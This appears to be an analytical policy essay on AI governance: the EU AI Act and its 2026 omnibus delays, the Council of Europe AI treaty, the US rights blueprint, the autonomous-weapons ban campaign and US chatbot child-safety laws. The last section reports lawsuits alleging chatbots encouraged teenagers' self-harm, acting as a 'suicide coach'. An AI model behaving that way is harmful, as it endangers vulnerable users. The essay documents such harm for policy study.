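The three governments did not get what they wanted, but the final Act divides its rules for general-purpose models into two tiers. All developers of these models must document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and adversarially test them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order.

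In the Act, "systemic risk" includes harm to fundamental rights, but much of the preamble's explanation of the term comes from the debate about catastrophe. The preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and problems of control. Druzin and colleagues are right that the Act doesn't confront extinction directly, but they go too far in saying it ignores the possibility of AI escaping human control.

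The code of practice that followed in July 2025 leans further towards the existential-threat frame. Every signatory whose models carry systemic risk must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and other harms to rights appear in a broader list for companies to consider. Rights groups had criticised this order of priority during the drafting. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign.

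### What the omnibus delayed, cut and added

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission refused. Four months later it proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Euronews (2025) reported that the proposal would delay the duties for AI that analyses CVs, evaluates exams or assesses loan applications until December 2027. Parliament and the governments agreed on a text in May 2026.

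The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

| Provision of the AI Act | After the omnibus |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, schooling and policing, including the rights assessment | Delayed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Delayed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
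| AI in machinery | Moved to the separate rules on machinery |
| Staff training in AI | Employers must support it but need not ensure any particular level |
| Public register of systems whose makers judge them not to be high-risk | Kept, with less information |
| Ban on live biometric identification by police | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

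The official reason for the delay, which was partly true, was that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready, so compliance would cost more than expected. The Act leaves much of the detail to private standards bodies, where engineers and company representatives do most of the drafting. It is easier to agree on a standard for the strength of a ladder than on one for acceptable discrimination. Hennessy and Mügge found in *European standardization in flux* that the Commission took an unusually large part in the working groups' discussions, especially on fundamental rights. The rights framing had therefore put clauses into the law that nobody yet knew how to apply, which gave its opponents a respectable argument for delay.

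Supporters of the delay did not have to argue against rights. According to the regulation's preamble, the changes do not reduce the protection of health, safety or fundamental rights. Krebs and Jackson's idea of rhetorical coercion would predict this, since a minister who can't publicly oppose a right can still ask for more time. Campaigners rejected the preamble's claim. Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), a joint appeal with EDRi and other groups, argued that the omnibus emboldened industry lobbying and normalised reopening hard-won protections. Member states, as well as industry, had raised serious concerns about the timetable, according to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

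For some products the delay may be permanent. The high-risk duties don't apply to a system that was already on the market when they begin, unless its maker significantly changes the design. A program for ranking job applicants that goes on sale in November 2027 may therefore never have to comply, though it would have under the old date. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

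Campaigners limited some of the damage. The Act lets a company decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it is used in a high-risk field, but the company must then enter the system in a public register. The Commission wanted to abolish this requirement, and lawmakers refused. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, from a centre that works on the law affecting non-profit groups, credits civil society with stopping the Commission's most dangerous proposal. ECNL is describing its own success, but the text did move in the direction it wanted. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) is more critical, because companies no longer have to register a summary of their reasons or the countries where the system is on sale. Without the summary, outsiders can see that a company has exempted itself but not why.

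Moving machinery with AI under machinery law also weakens the protection of rights more than it first appears to. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* points out that machinery law deals with physical safety and wasn't designed for the full range of threats to rights. An AI system in a warehouse may never injure anyone but still set the pace of work and monitor every employee.

The right to non-discrimination and the right to data protection conflicted over how companies check for bias. A company can't easily check whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to it, and data-protection law restricts the use of that information. The omnibus lets more companies use it to check for bias, under safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* reports that civil society groups opposed this, while lawmakers of all kinds treated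 reducing bias as a public interest comparable to data protection. Both sides appealed to "fundamental rights", so that appeal could not settle the matter.

The new ban on "nudifier" apps is the clearest gain. Its legal justification cites dignity, privacy and the rights of the child in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It covers systems built to make such images, and general systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban probably made the rest of the package easier to vote for. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* quotes two of Parliament's lead negotiators in support of the deal, one on making it easier to build AI in Europe and the other, Michael McNamara, on protecting human dignity.

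The duties for the most powerful models, which owe more to warnings of catastrophe than the delayed duties do, survived. These rules had already applied for a year, had a code of practice, and burden a few large developers, most of them foreign. The delayed high-risk rules would have reached thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, which had far more reason to complain. Given these differences, the outcome doesn't show that lawmakers found catastrophe more persuasive.

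### A treaty with one ratification

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* describes two years of negotiations among the council's members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States.

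States that join the convention must keep the public sector's use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to protect equality and privacy, require transparency and oversight, and give people a remedy when AI seriously affects their rights. They must also assess risks throughout a system's life and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention exempts national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security.

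The main dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The United States led a group of governments that wanted to leave them out unless a state chose otherwise, while the EU wanted them included. Under the compromise, each state must address the risks from private companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, includes three declarations on this point. Norway will apply the principles to companies, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on the AI Act.

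The EU therefore promised to meet its treaty duties largely through a law it was then postponing. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, eight days after negotiators agreed the omnibus. Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

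By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. No EU country has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article in Portfolio, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls a treaty in this condition "expressive hard law". The convention has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it works as a signal, and states gain a reputation for supporting rights without having to change their laws in detail. General treaty law does oblige signatories not to defeat a treaty's purpose before they ratify it.

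Ratifying the convention might not change much. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reported criticism that it lacks enforcement and creates loopholes. A conference of the parties would review how states carried it out, but could not fine anyone. The official commentary, which Druzin and colleagues quote, describes the convention's principles as "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality".

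Such wording is common. Qiu and Cheng (2026), in *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, analysed 47 international texts on AI and found agreement on safety, fairness and being "human-centric". They argue that this agreement is partly superficial, because the texts turn actions into abstract nouns. A phrase such as "the protection of dignity" doesn't specify who must protect whom, or what happens if they fail. The texts increasingly base "human-centric" on human-rights law, and often discuss "safety" in the language of security.

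### The American bill of rights that wasn't one

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022, set out five principles. AI systems should be safe and effective and should not discriminate. People should have control over their data, know when an automated system is making a decision about them and why, and be able to turn to a human instead. Despite its title, the Blueprint created no rights, and its legal notice described it as non-binding.

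Between October 2021 and January 2022, the White House asked the public about biometric technology, and the 130 responses helped shape the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics* (Stewart, Mullins and Greitens, 2025) examines this early stage. It distinguishes technology that identifies a person, such as a fingerprint reader, from newer technology that infers emotions or intentions from a face, voice or way of walking. It also describes a field with no established coalitions, no regular forum and no agreement about which authority was responsible. In Brussels, campaigners against facial recognition could turn to data-protection authorities with a legal mandate. The United States had no general federal privacy law and no equivalent agency, so framing the issue as one of rights produced a statement of principles that nobody had the job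 of enforcing.

Stewart and colleagues also write that the consultation resulted in Biden's 2023 executive order. That overstates its influence, because ChatGPT and the extinction warnings came between the two. Since President Trump revoked the order, the Blueprint's ideas have survived at federal level mostly in the budget office's 2025 rules for agencies. These rules kept impact assessments and appeals for the most consequential uses, but dropped an earlier duty to let people opt out where practicable.

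States have kept more of the substance, though little of it can be traced to the Blueprint. In 2024 Illinois amended its civil-rights law to forbid employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and to require them to notify workers of its use. Colorado passed a broader law the same year, requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but its legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. His order singled out Colorado's, suggesting that it might force models to produce false results. The order openly attacked the rights claim itself, which the omnibus had not done.

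The strongest American example of changed conduct comes from Illinois's biometric privacy law of 2008, passed 14 years before the Blueprint. It requires companies to get consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and lets individuals sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim under it. In November 2021 the company shut down the system that recognised faces in users' photographs and promised to delete more than a billion face templates. No other law discussed here led such a large company to switch off a working product, though Facebook cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason. The company has since returned to facial recognition for purposes such as catching fraudulent advertisements.

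### Can the law of rights deal with a catastrophe?

Critics of the rights frame have a good case that it works slowly. European public bodies won't have to write rights assessments for high-risk systems until nearly seven years after the open letter of January 2021, even if there is no further delay. Courts also usually need a victim, such as the Facebook users whose faces the company scanned, and a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet has no victims.

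Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life already obliges states to guard against extinction. This has some support in existing law, because states have a duty to protect life as well as not to take it. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths at a rubbish tip where experts had warned of a methane explosion. The UN committee that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights says the duty covers "reasonably foreseeable" threats.

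The closest precedent is a climate case, which shows that a court can consider a danger that threatens nearly everyone. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women who argued that their government had done too little about global warming. The court let the association bring the claim even though the harm was diffuse and much of it lay in the future, but it turned away the individual women who had applied with the association. The court based its ruling on the right to private and family life and did not rule separately on the right to life.

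The analogy is weaker on evidence. The Swiss case rested on decades of measurements and a broad scientific consensus, whereas Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no consensus about extinction from AI and say only that the risk is more than zero. A risk above zero is too low a threshold for a legal duty, since many dangers that no government could be expected to regulate also meet it. A court would need a reason to call the danger foreseeable, such as accidents or test results.

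A successful case might also change less than campaigners hope. The Swiss women began their legal action in 2016 and won eight years later. The court left Switzerland considerable freedom to choose its measures, and two months after the ruling the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. A similar judgment on AI might require a government to study the risk and adopt a plan, but would probably not order a halt.

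European politicians seem to treat catastrophic risks separately from rights. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that a European Parliament resolution proposed adding algorithmic transparency to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For technologies that threaten global security, the resolution called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

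Jurisdiction is another obstacle. The European court can't hear a case against the United States or China, where most frontier companies are based. The United States has ratified the UN treaty on civil and political rights, but individuals can't take complaints against it to the UN committee, and American courts don't treat the treaty as directly enforceable. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it.

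## Has a moral campaign against autonomous weapons led to a ban?

The campaign has not produced a ban. In November 2026, more than 13 years after a coalition of non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years drafting rules, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The campaign does have broad formal support, with more than 150 states voting each year for United Nations resolutions on the subject.

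An autonomous weapon picks its target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. Whoever switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Such a weapon need not look like a robot or use AI. A drone whose remote operator chooses the targets is not an autonomous weapon.

### The landmine model

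Campaigners against autonomous weapons took much of their plan from the ban on anti-personnel mines, which Richard Price studied in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Mines mostly hurt civilians, often years after a war, and the surgeons and aid workers who treated them supplied photographs and numbers. Opponents of mines appealed to rules that armies already accepted, above all the rule against weapons that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, and likened mines to poison gas. Governments then had to explain in public why they needed mines. The 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covered mines, but its members decide by consensus and in 1996 agreed only on weak restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and they signed it in Ottawa in December 1997 without the United States, Russia or China.

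### Why a large organisation took up the cause

Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, has asked why campaigners took up mines and neglected other weapons. Her *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011) argued that a few well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, act as gatekeepers. When one of them adopts an issue, smaller groups and donors follow. When they all decline, the issue tends to stall, however serious it is. Opponents of depleted-uranium ammunition had campaigned for years without that backing, and autonomous weapons were then in much the same position. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, and several colleagues had founded a committee for robot arms control in 2009, but there were no known victims yet, and the subject sounded like science fiction.

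Carpenter and three colleagues later ran focus groups with people who worked in such organisations, and published the results as *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014). When participants judged particular issues, they talked mainly about the nature of the issue and about relations among organisations, such as who already worked on it. Keck and Sikkink's conditions, bodily harm and a short causal chain, cover only the nature of the issue.

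In 2012 the British group Article 36 called for a ban on "autonomous armed robots". Human Rights Watch took up the issue that November with a report called *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. The coalition that started work in London in April 2013 also chose the blunter phrase "killer robots".

Carpenter's research gives some reason to doubt that the name "killer robots" deserves credit for what followed. She interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), and she wrote in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that most of the science-fiction framing came from the media and independent bloggers, not from the campaign's own organisations. Those organisations didn't avoid it entirely, as Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, wrote approvingly about the film *RoboCop* in 2014. The new name also arrived along with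 new organisational support, as happened in the campaign that began to call female circumcision mutilation, and no comparison campaign had one without the other. If gatekeepers matter as much as Carpenter thinks, Human Rights Watch's support probably counted for more than the name.

### Geneva and New York

The members of the conventional weapons treaty took up the issue quickly, agreeing in November 2013 to discuss it. Delegates from 87 countries came to the first meeting in May 2014, according to Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), and heard 17 lawyers, roboticists and ethicists disagree about the weapons. In 2019 a formal group of government experts agreed on 11 guiding principles, which affirmed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Another principle was that nobody should anthropomorphise the technology, which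 seems to criticise the phrase "killer robots".

The talks stalled in December 2021, when the treaty's members ended their sixth review conference, held about every five years, without agreeing to negotiate. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, complained that deciding by consensus let a few governments block the majority, and compared the situation to the one that had led to the treaties on mines and cluster munitions.

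Supporters turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Seventy states made a joint statement there in 2022. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross committee jointly called for new law, which Guterres wanted states to conclude by 2026, as Stop Killer Robots noted. The Assembly has voted on a resolution every year since, usually in December, after an autumn vote in its First Committee, which handles disarmament.

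| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | General Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | 163 for | Usually votes in December |

The 166 votes for the 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons were a record, as Human Rights Watch (2024) noted. But the totals have changed little in four years, and some of the variation reflects which delegations were present. The total rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the Assembly because five small or poor countries, among them Botswana and Grenada, voted the second time, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

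Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm to spread rapidly once about a third of states had adopted it. More than three-quarters of the UN's members voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, but no treaty followed. One reason is that a yes vote commits a government to very little. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution while opposing a treaty. In 2025 the Assembly asked the Geneva group to finish a set of "elements" with a view to future negotiations, which disappointed campaigners. The votes show how many governments are willing to support the campaign publicly, and most of these governments have no such weapons to give up.

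The most concrete result of the resolutions was a new forum. Klare reports in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the Assembly in 2024 ordered informal talks in New York for the following year, open to all member states and to non-governmental groups. A majority of the Assembly could go further and launch treaty negotiations, as it did in 2016 for a ban on nuclear weapons. That treaty has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

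### The 2026 deadline

Since 2024 the Geneva experts, under a Dutch chair, had been revising a "rolling text", a draft of what an agreement might contain. On 4 September 2026 they adopted their final report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported both the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had agreed and the campaign's accusation that the United States and Russia had weakened the text. The experts didn't decide whether an eventual agreement should be binding.

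At the seventh review conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. After talking through the last night, delegates settled for less. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will have two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

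Guterres wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but states have not yet agreed to negotiate one. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes his deadline as one for launching negotiations, but states missed that deadline too. The experts' mandate has expanded, however. In 2023 they were asked to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and they may now write the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

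Because the talks run by consensus, states that object to a ban can block it. Russia stalled the talks and the United States opposed binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on *The Guardian*. States can also stall without arguing about weapons. Stop Killer Robots complained that the members' annual meeting in 2025 shrank to half an hour of administrative decisions, and in 2026 disputes over procedure kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention at all.

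### Dignity, civilians and control

Campaigners' first argument is about dignity. When a machine kills someone by matching sensor readings to a profile, nobody has considered that particular person's life. Campaigners think this would be wrong even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier. Critics answer that an artillery shell doesn't consider its victims either. A campaigner can reply that the gunner at least could have, though a gunner firing from 20 kilometres away can't consider them in much depth.

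The argument from civilian harm rests on existing law, under which an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. A machine may not recognise that a man is surrendering, or that a farmer carries a rifle to shoot foxes. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that these weapons' effects are hard to predict and limit. This argument is easier to make to a military lawyer, but its strength depends on how well the machines perform, which is improving.

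"Meaningful human control", a phrase Article 36 introduced in 2013, draws on both arguments. It requires someone to understand the weapon and the situation well enough to prevent unlawful killing and to be held responsible for it afterwards. The phrase is vague enough that one government may take it to mean that a person approves every strike, and another that a commander sets the area, the hours and the type of target, then lets the weapon operate on its own.

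States mostly repeat the argument about control. After the committee's first vote in 2023, Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Guterres goes further than most governments. He has said that machines that can kill without human control are "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and should be illegal, according to the American radio station WZDM. The 11 principles of 2019, which the military powers accepted, include human responsibility but not dignity.

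Even resolutions sympathetic to the campaign rely heavily on security arguments. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes the concerns that states listed that year, including an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. Military leaders could share all of these concerns. Governments have therefore taken up the campaign's subject more readily than its moral reasoning, which may be why so many supported the resolution.

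### What the military powers reply

American officials say that people should exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording comes from a Pentagon directive dated 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, so the report can't have prompted it. People can exercise this judgment before launch, which leaves room for weapons that choose their own targets. At Geneva in 2018 the American delegation also argued that autonomy could spare civilians by making attacks more precise. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had made a related case in 2010, arguing that a machine, unlike a frightened soldier, has no need to shoot first to protect itself. His claim assumes that the machines work as intended, and armies publish little that would let outsiders check it.

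Russia maintains that the existing laws of war are enough. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using autonomous weapons, but it defined them as systems that few armies would want to buy. Under its definition, the weapons must, among other things, be impossible to switch off and evolve beyond what people expect.

The race frame has recently become more prominent in the American position. In 2024 the United States voted for a separate Assembly resolution on military AI. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Its delegates said the text risked a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links this objection to President Trump's talk of winning a race. In 2026 the Pentagon refused to promise the AI company Anthropic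 that it would keep Anthropic's model out of autonomous weapons.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists Britain, France and the United States among the nine opponents, although all three had publicly committed to such control in 2022 and said they already maintained it.

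Public opinion gives these governments some leeway. Michael Horowitz reported two survey experiments in a 2016 article, *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*. Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops.

### A weapon with no fixed shape

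In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compare the campaign with earlier ones, including those against mines and blinding lasers, and argue that it copied the wrong model. A mine is an object that a treaty can define and an inspector can hold, but autonomy is a function that software can add to a drone, a missile or a gun turret. Some air-defence systems have been able to fire on their own for decades. A ban on particular kinds of weapon would therefore cover too much or too little.

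Victims of autonomous weapons are also hard to identify. A mine injury shows what kind of weapon caused it, but a drone strike leaves the same wounds whether a person or a program chose the target. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made drones capable of autonomous attack had pursued retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not establish that the drones had chosen anyone by themselves. If Rosert and Sauer are right, the earlier comparison of frames was too generous in crediting this campaign with identifiable victims.

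They recommend demanding human control as a general obligation instead of a ban on a type of weapon, and relying more on the argument from dignity, because better sensors can't refute it. The campaign has partly adopted the first recommendation. It now asks states to prohibit weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. The military powers have resisted this too, which suggests that the campaign's choice of model was not the main obstacle.

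The ban on blinding lasers supports the same conclusion. States adopted it in 1995, under the convention that is now deadlocked and before any army had used the lasers widely, so states don't always wait for victims before banning a weapon. But armies could do without the lasers. In *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, a review of security campaigns, Krause (2014) identifies uncertainty about policy, room to reframe the issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships as key to success. The campaign against autonomous weapons has had all four to some degree, though none of its partners is a leading military power.

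### Whether the wars of 2026 moved anyone

On Keck and Sikkink's scale, the campaign has reached the third stage. It put the weapons on the agenda, gave officials the language of human control, and won expert meetings, a New York forum and now a drafting mandate. It has not led to new international law, and there is little sign that any army with the technology has held back because of it. This is roughly what their theory predicted for a campaign with a sympathetic cause and a target that is hard to shame.

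The use of AI in recent wars has not changed this. In a briefing for diplomats in August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) cited press reports on AI drones in Ukraine, on the American military's reliance on AI against Iran, and on Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people as suspected militants. The last two examples involve software that helps people choose targets, which raises the same moral worry but falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Activists say that drones that strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but are not yet widespread. Pressure to use them is growing because they can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link to their pilot.

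Support for negotiations rose. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) attributes the call for a treaty to the use of these weapons in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. That may be part of the reason, but the text was also more developed and the review conference was approaching, and either could have persuaded cautious governments to join. The committee's vote rose from 156 to 163, one short of its 2023 total.

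The main opponents did not soften their positions. The United States hardened its position in 2025, before its war with Iran, so the war can't explain the change. Ukraine has strong military reasons to want autonomous drones, but it was among the countries that backed or would accept a protocol, perhaps because Russia was blocking it.

War has meanwhile weakened the landmine treaty, the campaign's model. Between December 2025 and February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it, citing the threat from Russia. These democracies had accepted the norm against landmines and, for the most part, destroyed their stocks, but they concluded that they might need the weapon.

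## How far has concern for children moved AI law?

Since 2025, parents who say a chatbot harmed their child have helped to win laws in New York and California that grow stricter each year. These parents meet Keck and Sikkink's conditions for a successful campaign better than the opponents of autonomous weapons do, because they can name the victims and shame the company that sells the chatbot. Congress has passed no chatbot law, and the state laws do almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

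### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In the spring of 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas made the ban a condition of federal funding. His first version would have denied states that regulated AI access to a $42 billion broadband fund, and a later version only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to The Star's *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025), a Reuters report. Democrats said the later text still put the $42 billion at risk.

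The ban's opponents had little else in common. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 attorneys general, and groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Attorneys general wanted to keep enforcing their states' laws. Musicians wanted to keep the ELVIS Act, a 2024 Tennessee law against AI imitations of artists' voices. The conservative populist activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and called the ban an "AI amnesty" for technology monopolies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*. Supporters replied that the country needed the ban to compete with China.

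Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the leading Republican critic, agreed to a compromise with Cruz on Sunday 29 June. The ban would last five years and exempt state laws on child online safety and artists' likenesses, as long as they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that Blackburn agreed partly because she hoped Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

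That night LawAI, a legal research institute, published an analysis arguing that the proviso invited litigation and that the exemptions would probably fail. A coalition of more than 130 organisations, many of them concerned with children's safety, made the same objection. Cruz wouldn't remove the wording. On Monday night Blackburn withdrew, saying in a statement to MeriTalk that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on Tuesday the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

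The count makes the opposition look larger than it was, since Cruz voted against his own proposal once it had lost. The 47 Democrats and allied independents needed only four Republicans to win. Some Republicans had reasons unconnected with children. Axios (2025) reported that they objected because their own states had AI laws they valued, and because the ban put popular internet grants at risk. The amendment's supporters also differed on what they had won. Senator Ed Markey said that Congress "will not sell out our kids", while Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

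The order of events is better evidence than the vote count that concern for children mattered. Blackburn had accepted a five-year ban but gave it up within about a day, after lawyers and campaigners told her the exemption for children wouldn't hold. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, also links her reversal to the coalition's letter. But Bannon and Davis were reportedly calling her office that Monday too, and Nashville's musicians are her constituents. Concern for children probably explains when the deal collapsed, but most of the votes that made it vulnerable came from Democrats and from Republicans defending their states.

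The vote left states free to impose new duties but created none itself. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump told the officials drafting a federal replacement not to override state child-safety laws. This suggests that opponents of state regulation could no longer attack those laws openly.

### From lawsuits to statutes

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following long conversations with a chatbot. According to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, lawyers in such cases typically claim defective design, failure to warn users, negligence and deceptive marketing. These are ordinary consumer claims that need no new AI law. Lawyers who make them treat the chatbot as a product, while the companies would prefer to call its output protected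 speech. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case on free-speech grounds. The parties later settled, so the argument never went to a jury in that case.

Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had also died by suicide, testified beside Garcia before a Senate committee in September 2025. He said ChatGPT had begun as a homework helper and become "a confidante, and then a suicide coach". That month OpenAI announced safety features for teenagers, which Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* described as a possible attempt to ward off federal regulation. In November Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. No statute required either step, so fear of damages and bad publicity probably influenced the companies more than any law did.

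Governor Newsom signed California's first companion-chatbot law in October 2025. The same day, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. He said the bill could amount to a ban. California and New York have since gone further.

| Law | Main duties |
|---|---|
| New York, in force November 2025 | Tell users at the start, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human; have a protocol for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
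| California, in force January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI where a user might be misled; publish a suicide-prevention protocol; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; guard them against sexually explicit images |
| California, signed September 2026 | Assess the model's risks to children; show what the company did to remove them; submit to an independent audit |
| New York, signed October 2026, in force January 2027 | With users under 18, no claim to be human or to have feelings or a relationship; no flattery, sexual content, or encouragement of secrecy, isolation or self-harm |

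The 2025 laws mostly require a notice and a plan, while New York's second law regulates how the chatbot behaves. The attorney general can sue, and the penalties include shutting the chatbot down and destroying data, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press report. Enforcement may be difficult. In the same report, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The law bans flattery without defining it, so a tutoring chatbot that praises a pupil's essay might violate it.

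The best evidence that framing matters comes from comparing these laws with the bills on catastrophic risk. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which required a yearly independent audit, but two years later he signed a bill requiring an independent audit for risks to children. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act only without its ban on releasing dangerous models, but ten months later she accepted the power to shut down a companion chatbot.

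Framing may not be the only reason the child-safety laws succeeded. A company can comply with them by changing what minors see or by excluding minors, whereas a ban on release could block its main product. Hochul was also campaigning for re-election at a time of growing public alarm about AI in general.

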